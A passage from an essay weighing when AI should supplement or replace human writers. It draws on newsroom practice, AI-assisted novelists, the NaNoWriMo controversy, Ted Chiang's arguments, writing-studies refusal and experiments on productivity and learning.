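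He does lose some of the reviewing, which Flower and Hayes also consider thinking. Sometimes a sentence is awkward because the writer hasn't decided what to say, and a tool that smooths it may hide the problem. This version therefore suits a writer better once the ideas, and not just the draft, are finished.

In its guidance on the *Shy Girl* case, the Authors Guild advises authors not to let AI write for them but generally permits using it for research and outlining, provided that they put any borrowed ideas in their own words. A teacher writing in Norton Learning Blog's *From Plato’s “Literacy Crisis” to Generative AI* (2026) also has students use AI early on, for example to weigh research methods, while insisting that "writers still steer".

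Early help seems fairly safe for choosing a research method, but it is riskier for a personal essay. Suppose the man asks AI for an outline and gets an opening on the smell of engine oil, a section on each of three tools, and a closing lesson about patience. He could then write every word himself and never discover that he had a different subject in mind.

#### An AI draft that a person revises

The loosest version, in which AI writes a draft, also has institutional support. WMed's *Academic Writing and Publishing* allows staff and students at the US medical school to have AI draft early versions of scholarly text for later refinement. *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026), a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, would let researchers generate a complete draft from notes if they disclose it fully and verify the result. Fodrey and colleagues used AI "as a drafting and synthesis tool" when they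 merged the work of three committees into one statement. This use is fairly easy to defend because the committee members had already done much of the thinking.

The garage essay is harder. If the man types in a few notes about the garage, the jars and his father's death, the model has to fill the gaps with general remarks about grief or invented details. Dan Gerstein, the head of Gotham Ghostwriters, says in Mediabistro's *Ghostwriters Just Got an AI Rulebook. Here's What's in It* (2026) that AI can't extract stories that "exist only in the author's head". He sells the services of people who do extract them, but he is right that the model can't draw on memories the man hasn't shared.

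A bad AI draft could still help. The man may read that the garage was "a place of quiet wisdom", disagree, and start writing what it was really like. Reviewing the draft would then have made him think, and if he replaced most of it, the essay might be as much his own as one he had started alone. But this takes energy and a willingness to throw away polished sentences, and people often turn to AI because they are short of time. If he only corrects the make of his father's car and the date of the funeral, he can vouch for the facts, but the essay's main idea will not have come from him.

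This still counts as a supplement if his notes already include the main idea, that the jars made him realise how little he knew his father, and the model helps him express it. If the notes contain only "essay about clearing Dad's garage, 1,000 words", the model has replaced him as the writer, even if he edits the result.

### Is "supplement" too vague to guide anyone?

Critics can fairly say that almost anyone could claim to follow a rule that AI should only supplement the writer, since "supplement" can cover both a spelling check and a revised AI draft. A ban has the same problem. Gotham Ghostwriters' working group points out that a writer can't obey an instruction to use no AI at all, because ordinary grammar checkers and web searches now contain it.

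The guidelines replace the general word with a list of 18 uses, roughly in order of how likely clients are to object, from transcribing interviews to generating text that nobody will revise. Writer and client go through the list and agree on what to allow. For academic publishers, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025) similarly recommends deciding for each activity whether to permit it and whether authors must declare it to editors, readers or both. The Authors Guild added a framework to its advice in 2026 because different uses raise different concerns.

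Lists work well for contracts, where both sides mainly need to know what the other expects, but they are less useful for measuring how much a person contributed. "Initial drafts of text content that will be revised later" is a single item on the ghostwriters' list, however much of the draft survives the revision. Other rules also measure contribution poorly, because they depend on words whose meaning people will disagree about. Georgetown University's *Principles of Critical AI Literacy* asks for "substantial" human writing or conversation alongside any use of AI, and the Authors Guild's best practices require disclosure of an "appreciable" amount of AI text.

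The rule becomes much more precise once people decide what a piece of writing is for. The tutor's four-word limit is easy to follow and makes sense in a session meant to teach the student, but it would be silly for a hospital that needs a clear leaflet by Friday. Fodrey and colleagues leave teachers free to ban AI, allow some uses or make it a subject of study, depending on what the course is meant to teach. In economic policy, Brynjolfsson similarly prefers broad incentives to rules about particular tools, because he doubts that officials can identify in advance which technologies will augment workers.

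Under the supplement view, then, the right amount of AI help can differ for the same person on the same day. The man might let AI only ask him questions about the essay on his father, then let it write the advert for his father's tools.

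## The case for letting AI do the writing

The advert for the father's tools only has to sell them. If a chatbot writes it in ten seconds and a buyer turns up on Saturday, the man has lost nothing he cared about. People who defend letting AI do the writing think most writing is more like the advert than the essay. They also think that those who want AI only to supplement human writers turn the tastes of people who love writing into a rule for everyone else.

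Few advocates of letting AI do the writing would hand over everything. Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer newspaper in Ohio, has AI write news stories from his reporters' notes. Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist, has AI draft books from her outlines. She published more than 370 between February 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). In both cases, people decide what the text is about and the model chooses most of the words. The loosest version of the view that AI should supplement writers might allow this, but Quinn and Hart go further, because neither thinks a writer has any duty to compose the sentences.

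### Writing as a means to an end

People mostly write at work because they need the result, such as a customer who understands the refund policy. If AI-written text achieves that result, the time it saves is a gain.

In Quinn's newsroom, reporters send their notes to an "AI rewrite desk", where a staff member uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into a story, then checks it with the reporter. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says in CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained a day a week for reporting. One used the time to talk with farmers at their kitchen tables about their fear of losing their land to industry. "If AI can do part of our job, then why not let it", Quinn asked in an interview quoted on the technology site Slashdot.

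Newspapers have separated reporting from writing before. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes the old rewrite desks, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. Those journalists could ask about gaps in the notes, but a language model may fill them with something plausible.

Atassi runs the project, so her estimate of the time saved isn't independent. A reporter who writes the story may also notice what is missing from it, as the man did with his essay. But the desk mostly handles short, simple stories from the suburbs, and a reporter probably discovers little by writing up a routine council vote.

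### The evidence on time and quality

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Noy and Zhang (2023) tested the productivity argument in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two short writing tasks from their own field, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them. Participants could more than double their pay by earning good grades.

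In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the comparison group spent an average of 27 minutes on the second task. The group given access to ChatGPT spent 11 minutes less, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher, a medium effect. The effect on people who used ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of the group with access chose not to use it and between 10% and 20% of the comparison group did use it.

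ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. In the comparison group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41), but the correlation was only 0.14 among people who used ChatGPT for the second task. ChatGPT users with low grades on the first task gained one or two points and finished about 10 minutes sooner. Those with high grades saved about as much time and kept their grades.

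Most of these people had let ChatGPT replace them. A third of the group submitted its first answer unchanged. About half said they had edited it, but most of them worked for two minutes or less after pasting it in. People who edited for longer got no better grades. Noy and Zhang also had the same professionals grade raw ChatGPT output, and the participants' texts scored no higher. So for these tasks, graders saw no benefit from having a person revise the draft, which weakens the argument that human revision improves quality.

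However, the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. A short prompt could fully describe each one, and none required inside knowledge or accurate facts. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because their writing depended on knowing particular customers or products. Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs for these reasons. Their experiment used GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than current models and couldn't look anything up. Some of those limits have since eased, but a model still can't use information that nobody has written down or told it.

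Newer studies mostly confirm that AI saves time, but their other findings are more mixed. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) found that AI reliably speeds up writing but doesn't always improve it. It also found that on well-defined tasks less skilled people gain most, while skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied a wider range of people than the graduates in the 2023 experiment. They had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss, which meant reading several sources, identifying a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations above the less educated group. With an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both groups improved and the gap shrank to 0.14.

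Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better, so they hadn't simply pasted in text they didn't understand. The questions came only minutes later, though, so the results can't show what years of delegation would do to someone's writing. Effort also mattered more once the assistant was gone. Heavy users did well on the email even if they put little work into it, but only those who had also worked hard on it did substantially better on the questions.

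Cruces and colleagues also list experiments in which AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost, with no clear effect on average. In a university debating competition, AI helped the better debaters more. One explanation is that AI narrows the gap when it can supply nearly the whole answer, and may widen it when people have to judge which of its suggestions to follow.

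### Does AI give more people access to writing?

A rule that people should do their own writing is hardest on those who struggle to write. A job applicant with dyslexia might spend an evening on a letter that takes someone else twenty minutes, and still be rejected over the spelling. Someone applying in a second language has a similar problem. Rich people have long been able to pay an editor or a ghostwriter, and AI offers some of the same help for very little money.

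This argument caused a public row in 2024. National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo) is a challenge to write 50,000 words of a novel in November. At the end of August, the nonprofit that ran it declined to condemn AI and said that categorical condemnation had "classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’* reported. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 9/2/24* (2024) reproduces the nonprofit's reasons. It said that some writers can't afford to pay people for feedback, and that others need help because of how their brains work, how much education they have had or what language they are writing in. It also said that writers from minorities are less likely to get a publishing contract, so more of them have to pay to publish their own books.

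Many disabled writers were furious. The fantasy novelist C. L. Polk, quoted in The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war*, called it a "lie that scorning AI is ableist" and took the statement to mean that disabled people lacked what it takes to make art. In Boss Rush's *NaNoWriMo's AI Stance is a Blow to Disabled Creators* (2024), a former NaNoWriMo volunteer describes struggling on some days to string words together because of mental and physical disabilities, but would "sooner quit" than depend on AI to write. Four members of the organisation's writers' board resigned.

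Critics also pointed out that one sponsor, ProWritingAid, sold AI writing features. In *On AI and Accessibility*, Harstone (2024) suspected that the organisation had borrowed the language of social justice for financial reasons. It may have, but a financial motive wouldn't make its arguments wrong.

The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of AI. NaNoWriMo's reasons were mainly about getting feedback and spotting errors, which most supporters of the supplement view already accept, while the angriest replies were about AI writing the novel. NaNoWriMo had said in 2023 that using ChatGPT to write an entire novel "would defeat the purpose of the challenge", and its later reasons don't show otherwise. People enter because they want to have written a novel themselves, and a tool that writes it for them doesn't give them access to that.

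The access argument is much stronger for a benefits claim or a complaint to a landlord, where a person has to write to get something they need. The disabled writers who replied to NaNoWriMo had chosen writing as a craft, and their objections don't settle what is best for someone who just wants the boiler fixed. These writers also don't represent all disabled people. Harstone, who has learning disabilities and makes a living from writing, acknowledges that some disabled people favour generative AI, though they were a small minority of those she had spoken to.

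A former adult literacy worker raises a more practical objection in The Mary Sue, arguing that people who struggle to read can't find and correct AI's mistakes. So those who most need AI to write for them may be the least able to check its output. The problem is usually smaller for second-language writers, since many people read a language better than they write it. Cruces and colleagues found encouraging results for people with less education, but they didn't test people with disabilities or second-language writers.

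Strict rules against AI can harm disabled writers too. Harstone had used ProWritingAid for years before it began pushing generative suggestions, many of which she thought made her writing worse. She also worried about breaking publishers' bans on AI writing, because it was rarely clear what they covered.

### Is writing like arithmetic?

Defenders of AI writing expect people to leave composition to AI, as they left square roots to calculators. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and few mind, since they have moved on to harder problems. Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, and says his newspaper never felt a need to tell readers when it had used a spreadsheet.

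The comparison between AI writing tools and calculators works only if writing resembles arithmetic in the ways that make calculators harmless. The answer to 347 × 28 is 9,716 regardless of who asks or why. Calculators are so reliable that nobody repeats the calculation on paper. And someone who can't do long multiplication can still know that multiplying the monthly rent by twelve gives the yearly cost, so they can leave the arithmetic to a calculator and still work out what to calculate.

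A prompt such as "Complain about boiler, want money back" leaves open how angry to sound, which facts to put first and whether to threaten anything, and the model makes those choices. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted in Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* (2024), argues that "art requires making choices at every scale". The article rejects a comparison between AI and voice-to-text software for the same reason, since voice-to-text software leaves every word to the speaker.

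People also have to check the AI's output, which they don't have to do when Excel adds up a column. Atassi says the Cleveland AI's most common errors are in quotations, and that staff have caught every error before publication.

A writer who lets AI write the sentences may also hand over some of the thinking. That would have happened with the garage essay, but a notice that the office will close on Friday takes hardly any thought.

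Writing can also show that someone made an effort, which arithmetic rarely does. Noy and Zhang suggest that customers may have valued a company's messages partly because a person had put thought into them, and that demand could fall once this is no longer true. A letter of condolence is a clearer case, since a bereaved friend may care more that someone sat down to write it than how well it reads.

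The comparison with calculators is fairly good for product descriptions, meeting summaries and routine notices, because the facts are already settled, many wordings would do, and a person who knows the subject can check the result quickly. Even for these texts, it supports AI use more strongly for adults who can already write than for children, since schools still teach arithmetic by hand although every pupil will own a calculator.

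Earlier tools also did some lasting harm. Professional writers could lose out to AI as London taxi drivers did to satellite navigation, whatever everyone else gains.

### Should readers care who wrote it?

In September 2026, Thelyson Orelien's first novel, *It Was Either That Or Die*, won a leading French literary prize. It was in the running for another, the Goncourt, until the organisers dropped it over accusations that Orelien had used AI. His Canadian publisher later confirmed that he had. Hart notes in The Straits Times that critics had praised the book and that it was selling well before the accusations. She asks whether people who turn against a book only after seeing an AI label dislike the book itself or just AI.

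She argues that the words on the page didn't change, so if a reader enjoyed them in August, learning in October how they were written can't make the plot worse. Three French technology entrepreneurs made a similar argument that month when they launched the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction co-written with AI. "Only the work itself matters", they said, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). The organisers still require entrants to disclose their tools and methods, according to The Bookseller's *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France* (2026).

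Japan's Hoshi award, a science fiction prize that allows AI, offers some evidence that judges can admire work made with AI. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 award as partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. But one of the three had apparently used it only to name an imaginary disease, and another had heavily rewritten what ChatGPT produced. In 2022 a writer made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and the one that won a prize was mostly the writer's own work. These results support using AI to help writers more than using it to replace them.

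Hart argues from her sales instead. By her own estimate she has sold more than a million books and earned over $1 million in the first ten months of 2026, and she says that readers return books that are rubbish. She says that just typing "write me a book" produces trash, so she sets the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines. AI then drafts the whole book and edits it for plot and continuity, and a human proofreader makes the final corrections and rewrites some of the text.

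Her sales show that many people will pay for books made this way. They are weaker evidence that the books are good, because she publishes about 18 a month and says in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least one a month. She also has a business interest in the method, because she has trained several hundred people in it and is about to launch software for AI authors.

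Most of Hart's readers may not know that she uses AI. She publishes under more than ten other pen names and mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it because, she says, nobody asked about her creative process before. She could add that readers seldom learn about ghostwriters either, and that a label would put people off books they might have enjoyed. Experiments that hide the author can test whether readers would have enjoyed them. But a reader's right to ignore where a book came from doesn't entitle its author to conceal it, and readers who do care can't take it into account unless they are told.

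## The case for writing without AI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang disagrees with Hart's view that only the words on the page should matter to a reader. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he imagined a machine that makes a new, emotionally moving picture every time someone presses a button. He doubted that anyone could love every picture, because people who could immediately get another would see each one as disposable. For Chiang, part of what moves people in a painting is knowing how it came about.

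Chiang is one of several writers and teachers who want people to do their own writing. Some object mainly to AI-written sentences, while others avoid every kind of AI help.

### Chiang's argument from choices

In the *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) describes art as the result of many choices. Writing a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices, one for each word, but someone who types a 100-word prompt makes only roughly 100, so the model has to fill in the other 9,900. The model might average the choices of other writers, which makes the story bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.

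Chiang thinks the small choices in a story matter as much as the large ones. A defender of AI fiction could argue that the 100 choices in the prompt, such as the plot and the ending, are the important ones. But Chiang doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same. The garage essay supports him, since one remark about the jars changed what the whole essay was about.

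Chiang makes one claim about quality and another about authorship, and better models would weaken only the first. Post-training steers models away from the average of their training text and towards replies that graders prefer, so their fiction won't necessarily stay bland. But if a model writes a superb story from a 100-word prompt, the person who wrote the prompt still didn't make most of the choices in the story.

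Long exchanges with a model are harder to dismiss because they can contain many choices. Chiang accepts that someone who controlled an image generator closely enough could deserve to be called an artist. He describes how the film director Bennett Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise its images repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 to get 20 for an exhibition. He also allows that a person who typed 100,000 words of prompts to get a novel of the same length might count as its author. But he doubts that companies want to build a tool for working this way, because they sell these programs as a way to produce a lot with very little effort.

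Ordinary chatbots already allow something similar on a smaller scale. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced an article took 13 rounds, and a writer who rejects six openings before keeping one has made choices that can't be measured by counting typed words. Tim Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes “Art”*, calls Chiang's definition of art "pretty darn vague". The definition doesn't specify how many choices are enough, but it still helps with clear cases. A columnist who argues with a chatbot over every paragraph may well count as the author, but Hart publishes about 18 books a month and can't have weighed many of their sentences.

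Chiang also accepts AI as a source of ideas. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and Chiang told Erickson that a writer could use AI in the same way. The coins prompted Dick to write, but they didn't write for him or make him faster. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang said it was hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work. But his argument from choices rules out only AI-written sentences, so avoiding AI altogether requires other reasons.

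### Everyday and technical writing

Chiang makes a separate argument about writing that isn't art, which is most writing. He thinks a text deserves a reader's attention only if its writer put effort into it. In 2024 Google withdrew an advert in which a father used its Gemini chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Chiang points out that people expected the letter to come from the child, even though nobody expected it to be original.

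This argument works for fan letters and condolences, but less well for a refund policy, which is worth reading if it is correct. Chiang admits that some text "simply needs to exist". He predicts that institutions will demand more of it as AI makes it easier to produce, until one person has a model expand a list into a document and another has a model turn the document back into a list. That could happen, but he offers no evidence that it will.

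In a 2025 blog post for MIT Comm Lab, which coaches scientists and engineers in communication, one of the coaches argues against using AI even in technical writing. The coach was giving a personal opinion and would object even if AI wrote superbly. Technical writing has little room for self-expression, the coach says, but it teaches engineers to explain things. They will need to do that in job interviews, when they train a colleague or when they disagree with their boss, and a chatbot can't do it for them. The post gives no evidence that practice at writing reports carries over to conversation, though it seems plausible.

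The coach also worries about losing the ability to judge a draft. A chatbot will suggest improvements to any text, even one it has just written, so a writer who always asks for suggestions may never learn when a piece is finished. Relying on a company is also risky, because a writer who has stopped practising may find it hard to leave if the subscription rises from $5 to $20 a month or an update makes the edits worse.

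### Refusal in writing studies

*Refusing Generative AI in Writing Studies* (2024), a guide that sets out ten premises for refusal, is the best-known case against AI among US writing teachers. In a passage quoted by Writing Commons, Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre call it premature to rebuild their field around such an uncertain technology. They propose to "opt out of active use" until the products fit the field's values better.

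Many of the reasons people give for writing without AI have little to do with the quality of the text. Critics object to AI companies' treatment of workers, environmental damage, and the use of other people's writing without permission. They also worry that students will lose practice in thinking, and that models push everyone towards one standard English. For example, if a student pastes in an essay written in a regional dialect, the model may change it to standard English without being asked.

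A company could answer several of these objections by licensing its training data, paying its workers well and running on clean power. But students would still lose writing practice if its product wrote their essays.

*Refusing AI*, by Fernandes, McIntyre and colleagues, is less strict than the word "refusal" suggests. It describes refusal as an informed choice by people who have the option, and says the aim is not to control anyone else. Fernandes discourages her students from using AI but teaches them how to cite it, and she puts little effort into catching those who use it. McIntyre was more concerned with stopping teachers from putting students' work into AI tools.

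In March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), a US association of writing teachers, affirmed in its *2026 Resolutions* (2026) that students and teachers in writing classes have the right to decline to use generative AI, or even to open an account. CCCC also says in the resolution that recent studies have found AI doesn't save time. That is too sweeping, since the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study finished much sooner with ChatGPT. However, their tasks needed no fact-checking, and teachers also have to learn the tools.

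*The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) agrees with much of the criticism of technology companies but argues against expressing it as a right. It argues that teachers can already choose their tools and should defend their choices with evidence about learning, as mathematics departments did with calculators. The post cites a 2025 survey in which 15% of US academics said their institution mandated AI use. It suggests that most of these respondents meant AI features built into ordinary software, and it found no American college that made writing teachers use AI in their teaching.

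The right to opt out of using AI makes more difference to students. *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026), by a teacher who builds AI into assignments, predicts "chaos" if any student can opt out. CCCC suggests offering alternative assignments. This is easy when AI is a small part of a course, but could mean teaching two courses when AI is the main subject.

### Why limited help may not stay limited

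People who favour AI as a supplement share many of these worries, and their answer is to limit what AI does. The strongest reason to avoid it altogether is that such limits may not last. The MIT Comm Lab post begins with editing because that is the use people find most acceptable. It cites a *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers in which 90% thought editing papers with AI could be appropriate. The post contains most of the following argument, though not in this order:

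1. A writer starts by using AI only to edit, which seems harmless.
2. The chatbot that tidies a paragraph will also write one, and asking for that takes no more effort.
3. One night the writer is short of time and asks for the paragraph. It is good enough, so asking again is easier.
4. Other people do the same, and managers and clients come to expect more text sooner. A writer who goes back to drafting alone falls behind.
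5. With less practice, the writer finds drafting harder and asks for more help at the next deadline.
6. A limit such as "editing only" therefore gives way, and the only safe rule is not to use AI at all.

The argument doesn't depend entirely on the fifth step, because deadlines and competition could push a writer towards AI drafts even without any loss of skill. The last step is the weakest. Some people find it easier to give something up than to ration it, but people who never use AI also face deadlines and competition, and the pressure may be worse because they save no time. A writer could also choose a tool like Writor, whose designers instructed it not to supply text for pasting.

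To test whether editing with AI leads writers to draft with it, researchers would need to follow the same writers for a year or more. They could randomly assign some to an editing tool and others to no AI, then offer everyone a full chatbot. If the argument is right, those who started with editing would later hand over more of their drafting, especially near deadlines, and wouldn't return to their old habits afterwards. If their use stayed steady, or both groups ended up delegating equally, the argument would look wrong.

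Researchers would also have to check what ends up in the text. *NIRVANA* (2026), a set of recorded student writing sessions, includes two students who would look alike in a log of their requests. One had ChatGPT write the first draft and barely changed it, while the other also asked for a complete essay but used it only as a reference and pasted none of it.

There is little evidence of this kind so far. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) calls it an open question how students' use changes even over one semester. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) covers three years of a computing course, but with different students each year. The UK student surveys also cover different students each year. In them, the share who put AI text directly into assessed work has grown since 2024. That rise fits the argument, but it could also come from better models or from new students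 who never went through an editing stage.

Other findings count against a steady increase in reliance. All seven students who told Hossain and Nawmi about wholesale outsourcing said they had stopped. In a Python programming course, *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that later classes made fewer short requests for finished code and did more checking, in several steps. But the students were different each year here too, and programmers can run their code to see whether it works, which may encourage checking in a way that essays don't.

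*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) reports on 283 Estonian students who repeatedly received and rated AI feedback on their essays. About a tenth found it unhelpful, and such complaints became more common towards the end of the semester. So repeated use doesn't always make a tool more attractive. But the feedback was part of the course, so the results can't show how much help students would have chosen for themselves.

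The argument is therefore worth taking seriously as a warning, especially for people who often write under pressure, but nobody has shown that limited use generally grows. Even limited help can change how people write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied an assistant that offered opinionated suggestions as people typed, and found that writers shifted from coming up with their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's.

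### Editors and the cost of abstaining

Writers have long had help from editors, who cut chapters and rewrite sentences, and from co-authors, who may write half the book. Chiang's argument suggests one reason to treat a program's help differently. When an editor rewrites a sentence, a person has still chosen the words for a reason, and the writer can ask what it was. A model can produce a reason on request, but in Chiang's view it has no intention to communicate anything.

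The MIT Comm Lab coach values contact with other people, such as the few minutes spent asking an officemate whether a sentence makes sense. But editors and officemates have limited time, so a writer can't hand them every email. Many people have no editor or officemate, and without a chatbot they may have no help at all.

Writing without AI is also harder for some people than for others. In *The New Calculator?* (2025), nine of 26 students used AI to adjust their writing, and six of those nine were not native English speakers. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that a ban on AI editing would be hardest on second-language writers.

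In *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies*, Fernandes and McIntyre argue that AI adds to an injustice that writing courses have long helped to maintain. They think teachers should stop penalising students for not writing standard English, and that AI works against this by making everyone conform to it. This is a good argument for changing how teachers mark essays, but it does little for someone applying for a job this week, because an employer may still reject a letter over its grammar.

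### Who should write without AI?

Refusing to use AI is easy to defend as a personal practice. Someone who wants to choose every word of a novel, or who dislikes how AI companies behave, doesn't need to prove that AI would make the writing worse. Readers may value the choice too, and some publishers and authors' groups now offer labels for human-written books.

A demand that everyone refuse AI is much harder to justify, and the refusal guide doesn't make it. Its objections about labour and the environment could support such a demand, since those harms don't depend on who uses the tools. AAUP's *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2026) calls the harms of current AI "unacceptable". *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* replies that a teacher who refuses ChatGPT for environmental reasons should also refuse Zoom and email. That doesn't follow if ChatGPT does far more damage than the other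 two, but someone who relies on the environmental argument would have to show that it does. The argument that limited help tends to grow doesn't support a universal rule either, because a tenant who goes from correcting letters with AI to having it write them all may lose nothing they care about.

The case is stronger for learners, because the finished essay is rarely the purpose of the assignment. Chiang compares using ChatGPT for college assignments to "bringing a forklift into the weight room", because the weights go up but the student gets no stronger. By this reasoning, even minor help can matter. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* notes that correcting a student's spelling may interfere with learning in some courses, presumably including those that teach spelling.

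But the forklift comparison assumes that AI does the writing for the student. Hossain and Nawmi cite research in which children improved their writing when teachers built a language model into lessons on writing strategies, and they conclude that the harm to thinking comes from how people use AI. In the cover letter experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who had practised with AI wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone. A teacher who bans AI may therefore stop some students from using it to avoid the work, but also deprive others of help in learning to write.

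## Does writing with AI weaken the writer's own skill?

People learn to write by working at it, so a tool that saves them work seems likely to weaken their skill, and most young Americans expect it to. But skill also depends on how much people learn from each minute of practice, and AI might increase that by showing them better examples than they would otherwise see.

Lira and colleagues separate AI's effect on the effort people put into practice from its effect on what they call the learning environment, which includes the examples and feedback that set how fast someone learns. AI can reduce effort and still improve the learning environment. A job applicant who spends half as long practising cover letters because of AI still learns more overall if they learn more than twice as much per minute, perhaps because the AI turns a clumsy paragraph into a clear one and they notice how. An applicant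 who sends the AI's letter without reading it neither practises nor sees an example.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) includes a model that helps explain when people will stop making an effort. In the model, a student gets both knowledge and a grade from writing an essay. If AI acts as a tutor, each minute of reading teaches more, so the student has a reason to read more. If AI writes the essay, the grade no longer depends on the student's work, and a student who cares mainly about the grade will read and write less. The same chatbot could therefore make one student better and another worse, so researchers have to measure the net effect with unassisted tests.

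### Learning from a good example

The most encouraging results come from three online experiments by Lira and colleagues. In the first, 2,238 people tried to improve a badly written cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: keep it short, make it easy to read, help readers navigate, don't overdo formatting, and make it easy to respond. Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote text to follow these principles, others practised on the same letter without the tool, and the rest didn't practise. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

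People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38). They had also spent less time on the practice letter (3.7 minutes instead of 4.2) and typed about a quarter as much, though 95% of them made at least one change to the AI's version. Most participants took another test the next day, and the AI group was still ahead (d = 0.41).

However, practising alone was a weak comparison. People who practised alone spent about four minutes rewriting a letter, and their only guidance was one improvement suggested by AI. On the second day, they did no better than people who hadn't practised at all.

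In the second experiment, a tougher test, nearly 3,000 people wrote a letter by themselves and revised it the next day. One group used the AI tool, another searched Google for examples and tips, and a third received comments and a rewritten letter from a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. When everyone rewrote a new letter without help, the AI group did better than the Google group (d = 0.46) and slightly better than the editors' group (d = 0.20).

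A third experiment, with 2,003 people, suggests why. One group only read a letter that AI had rewritten, which they couldn't edit and which wasn't labelled as AI-written. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool, and both groups did better than those who practised alone. People seem to have learned from the example, and working with the tool added no benefit that the test could detect. A textbook showing letters before and after editing might work just as well. The Google group had examples too, but probably not rewritten versions of their own letters.

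These experiments show that AI can teach people something about writing, but the test suited the tool very well. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every letter on the same five principles the lesson taught and the tool applied, so anyone who had studied the tool's version had in effect seen a model answer. The editors may have improved letters in ways the scores didn't measure. Anthropic's Claude gave similar scores, so GPT-4o probably wasn't just giving higher scores to its own style, but Claude applied the same principles.

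Lira and colleagues also asked people which of two letters was more likely to get its writer an interview. Readers chose the AI group's letters in 54% of these comparisons in the first experiment, against 50% for people who had practised alone. In the second experiment, the AI and editor groups tied at 51%, so readers did not favour the AI group over people with editors, even though it had higher checklist scores.

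A cover letter is also short and conventional, and participants were rewriting one that already existed, so they had little need to work out what to say. The man writing about his father's garage could have followed all five principles and still missed what his essay was about. Participants used the tool only once. Someone who has AI write every application for a year will see many good letters but may stop reading them closely. Lira and colleagues say repeated use could bring smaller benefits, or even harm.

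### A better essay without a better writer

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. A week later, all the students took a surprise test in which they answered a new essay question on the same subject without AI or notes.

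Graders rated the first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher in the group with access to AI, and the second essays, written without help, 0.24 higher. The second result is less certain, because a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve if AI had no effect.

The unaided essays improved most in their use of evidence (0.35 standard deviations), followed by style and clarity (0.27). The students who had used AI may have become better writers, but they also seem to have known more about carbon capture, since they did better on a factual test that day. People find it easier to write clearly about something they understand, so the experiment is better evidence that AI helped students learn a subject than that it taught them to write.

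Chat logs show that 61% of the students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Graders scored students who had it do the work 1.5 standard deviations higher on their first essay than students without AI, but 0.14 lower on an essay they wrote unaided a week later. Students who worked with ChatGPT scored only 0.09 higher than those without AI on the first essay and 0.23 higher on the second, although the second difference could be due to chance.

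The model predicts this, but 9% of the users is only about six students. They also chose to use AI in this way, so they may have cared less about the subject to begin with.

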